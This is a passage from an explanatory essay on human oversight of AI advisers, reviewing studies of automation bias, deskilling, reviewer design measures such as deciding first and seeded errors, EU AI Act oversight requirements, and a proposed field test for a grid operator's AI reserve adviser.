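A trial with physicians shows how people can follow an AI system too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the references-only group. The physicians had access to better answers but made little use of them. However, the researchers wrote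 the prompts for GPT-4 when it worked alone, and the written cases were tidier than the information real patients provide.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, three of the six answers contained planted errors. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the group with correct advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, which evidently did not protect them, although the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without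 it.

People follow bad advice from other people as well. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians read chest X-rays less accurately after receiving wrong advice, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A hospital that replaced the AI system with a senior colleague would still need to design the review carefully.

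One of the best results for a combined system comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial (Hernström et al., 2025). It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening that used AI to choose which images needed a second radiologist and to mark suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work. This shows that AI improved the radiologists' work, but the trial did not test AI alone, so it could not measure how much the radiologists added.

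### What happens when the advice goes bad

A reviewer matters most when a previously reliable system starts making more errors. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five earlier studies, with 1,074 participants in total, to see how well people cope when this happens.

In the chess study, people chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after 20 rounds. The share of good final moves dropped from 70% to 21% over the next five rounds, almost exactly the AI's new level, then recovered to 33% over the last five. Of the 48 people in this group who had done reasonably well beforehand, only four regained 90% of their earlier performance. Their first choices did not worsen in the same way, so the losses came from following the advice. Players might have recovered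 further if they had been given more than ten rounds to adapt.

Two other studies had people judge an image, see the AI's advice and then judge it again. The AI was wrong on 5 of 24 images. In the art study, participants judged 51% of those images correctly before the advice and 34% afterwards. In the dermatology study, whose participants had 15.5 years of experience on average, the figure fell only from 51% to 44%. But when the dermatology participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only about 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art study.

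The AI alone was right on 19 of 24 images, or 79%. By a rough estimate from these figures, the art group had to finish with at least 91% of those 19 right to beat the AI overall, and the dermatology group with 88%. Because both groups rarely accepted a correction, each would have needed about 87% of the 19 right before seeing the advice. That seems unlikely, since they got only about half of the other five right, though those images may have been unusually hard. The researchers set the AI's error rate, so the comparison would come out differently with a less accurate system.

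Wrong advice sometimes does little harm. In a trip-planning study, accuracy on the cases with wrong advice fell from 47% to 46%. Liu shows that the large differences in accuracy between easy and hard trips mostly existed before anyone saw the advice. An operator that looked only at final decisions could therefore blame automation bias for mistakes its staff would have made without the advice.

### Skill after months of assistance

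Bainbridge's prediction about lost skill is hard to test because researchers have to follow people for months and then take the machine away. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible bowel growths.

In the three months before the AI was introduced, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The 6-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

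The study was observational, however, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 at the same time, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed. Nobody randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed. Even with AI, endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. Since randomised trials have generally found that such AI increases detection, a change in patients or workload probably explains part of the drop. The study is a good reason to test for loss of skill, but it does not establish how much skill endoscopists lose after three months with AI.

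Evidence from pilots covers a much longer period. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. If control rooms are similar, a controller will still know how to order reserve after years with the adviser but may be worse at judging how much to order.

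### Designs that help reviewers

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is one of the better-supported designs. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi describe an experiment with 199 participants in which Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI recommendation. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, although participants liked them less. People in the chess, art and dermatology studies still followed bad advice after deciding first, so the design does not remove the problem. Deciding first also takes time. If a controller needed five minutes to set each reserve figure independently, 48 figures would take four hours a day, so the operator might require it only for the morning and evening peaks.

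Another option is to show the AI's advice only when people ask for it. Liu cites work by Nair and colleagues in which people who requested the AI's help were less likely to follow misleading advice than those who received it automatically. A controller who doesn't ask will also miss some good advice, so this option suits tasks that people already do well.

The evidence on confidence is weaker. Calibrated confidence means that when a person or system claims to be 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. In one of the studies Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made participants better judges of their own performance, but their accuracy when the AI was wrong fell by about 1 point, with a range of −9 to +6. A confidence score on the adviser's screen could direct the controller's attention to doubtful recommendations, but only if the score is lower when the adviser is wrong.

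There is a strong rationale for limiting reviewers' workload, but little direct evidence from human reviews of AI. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In California, analysts had 40 hours to review about 500 outage requests, or nearly five minutes for each. If managers cut the total to one hour because AI had already looked at the requests, analysts would have about seven seconds for each. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar limit during the San Francisco power cut.

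Fatigue may matter less in active work than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention suggests. In an English trial covering 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader read each batch of mammograms in reverse order, so that the two readers would not be tired on the same images. Reversing the order did not significantly change the number of cancers they found.

Seeded errors are deliberate mistakes that test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that people in laboratory searches often missed rare targets, but missed fewer after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators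 would stop trusting the computer. The grid operator can reduce that risk by telling controllers that it plants errors, revealing each error straight after the decision, and blocking any order based on it.

The operator can also use seeded errors to measure how often reviewers miss mistakes. Suppose it plants one error a week and the controllers miss 5 of 52 in a year. Their estimated miss rate is about 10%, with a range of roughly 3% to 21%. That would be strong evidence against the 55% miss rate in the high-dependence example, if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

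Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by taking manual control for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that is impractical. She also argued that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training. Her reasoning is convincing, but researchers have not yet shown how much practice a controller or an endoscopist would need to stay skilled. The colonoscopy results suggest that occasional work without AI may not be enough, since the endoscopists were still doing nearly half of their examinations without it.

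Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a machine that quietly compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. A graceful failure can meet this standard if the controller gets an alert.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

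These conditions are sensible, but they describe what reviewers should be able to do and don't set how many errors they have to catch. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had training and were free to reject the AI's advice. A hospital could meet the same conditions and still let many of the AI's errors through. The Act does not require providers to have reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's, to plant errors to test reviewers, or to give them regular practice without the system.

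For most uses of AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match separately. A second reviewer catches more errors when the two reviewers' misses are independent. If each misses 10% of errors, both miss 1% when their misses are independent and 5.5% when there is high dependence between them. In an experiment that Swain and Guttmann cite, the first inspection of some electronic equipment found 45% of the defects, and the next two found about 15% more each, for a total of about 75%. Three independent inspections at the first one's rate would have found 83%. Further inspections added little, and Swain and Guttmann recommend giving no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task.

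A required check can also become a formality. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector had to look up the correct tightness for a bolt and watch the gauge while a worker tightened it. In practice, the inspector asked the worker for the figure, and the worker watched the inspector instead of the gauge until the inspector said it was fine. The paperwork would have recorded a completed inspection. An analyst who assumed that the inspection caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

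*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This standard is demanding, but a grid operator could meet much of it with records it would collect anyway.

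### What a field test would have to measure

The operator needs to compare the controller alone, the AI adviser alone and the two together on the same cases, which it can do without letting the adviser run unsupervised. For each half hour in the trial, the controller writes down a reserve figure, sees the adviser's recommendation and then makes the final decision. Once actual demand and generation are known, engineers can work out which of the three figures would have been adequate.

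The engineers should separate the cases where the adviser was right from those where it was wrong. The first group shows how often the controller spoils a good recommendation, and the second shows how often the controller misses a bad one. Liu recommends reporting both, because a reviewer who rejects everything would look excellent on the second measure alone. The engineers should also record the size of each error, the time spent on each review and the number of other tasks the controller was handling.

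If the AI adviser errs 2% of the time, it will make 50 errors in about seven weeks. A controller who misses 10% of errors would miss around 5 of them, and one who misses 55% would miss around 27, so a short trial would easily be enough to distinguish the two. Dangerous errors that occur once in 10,000 recommendations would appear less than twice a year, so the operator would have to rely on planted errors and replays of past emergencies to measure how often controllers miss them.

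The test also has to involve controllers like those who will use the adviser, under real conditions. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) describes a nine-level scale for judging whether a technology is ready for its users. The top three levels require tests with representative users in the real operating environment, followed by systematic monitoring of how people and the system perform together. The adviser's test should therefore include night shifts, new controllers and days with several alarms, and part of it should be repeated after each update. It should also simulate a sudden fall in the adviser's accuracy to measure how long controllers take to notice and how much they recover.

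Loss of skill will take longer to detect. The operator could test controllers at the start, after six months and after a year by having them plan similar past days without the adviser, and compare their results with those of colleagues who have not yet begun using it. But controllers who write down their own figure every half hour are getting regular practice, so their results would not apply to a control room that skips that step.
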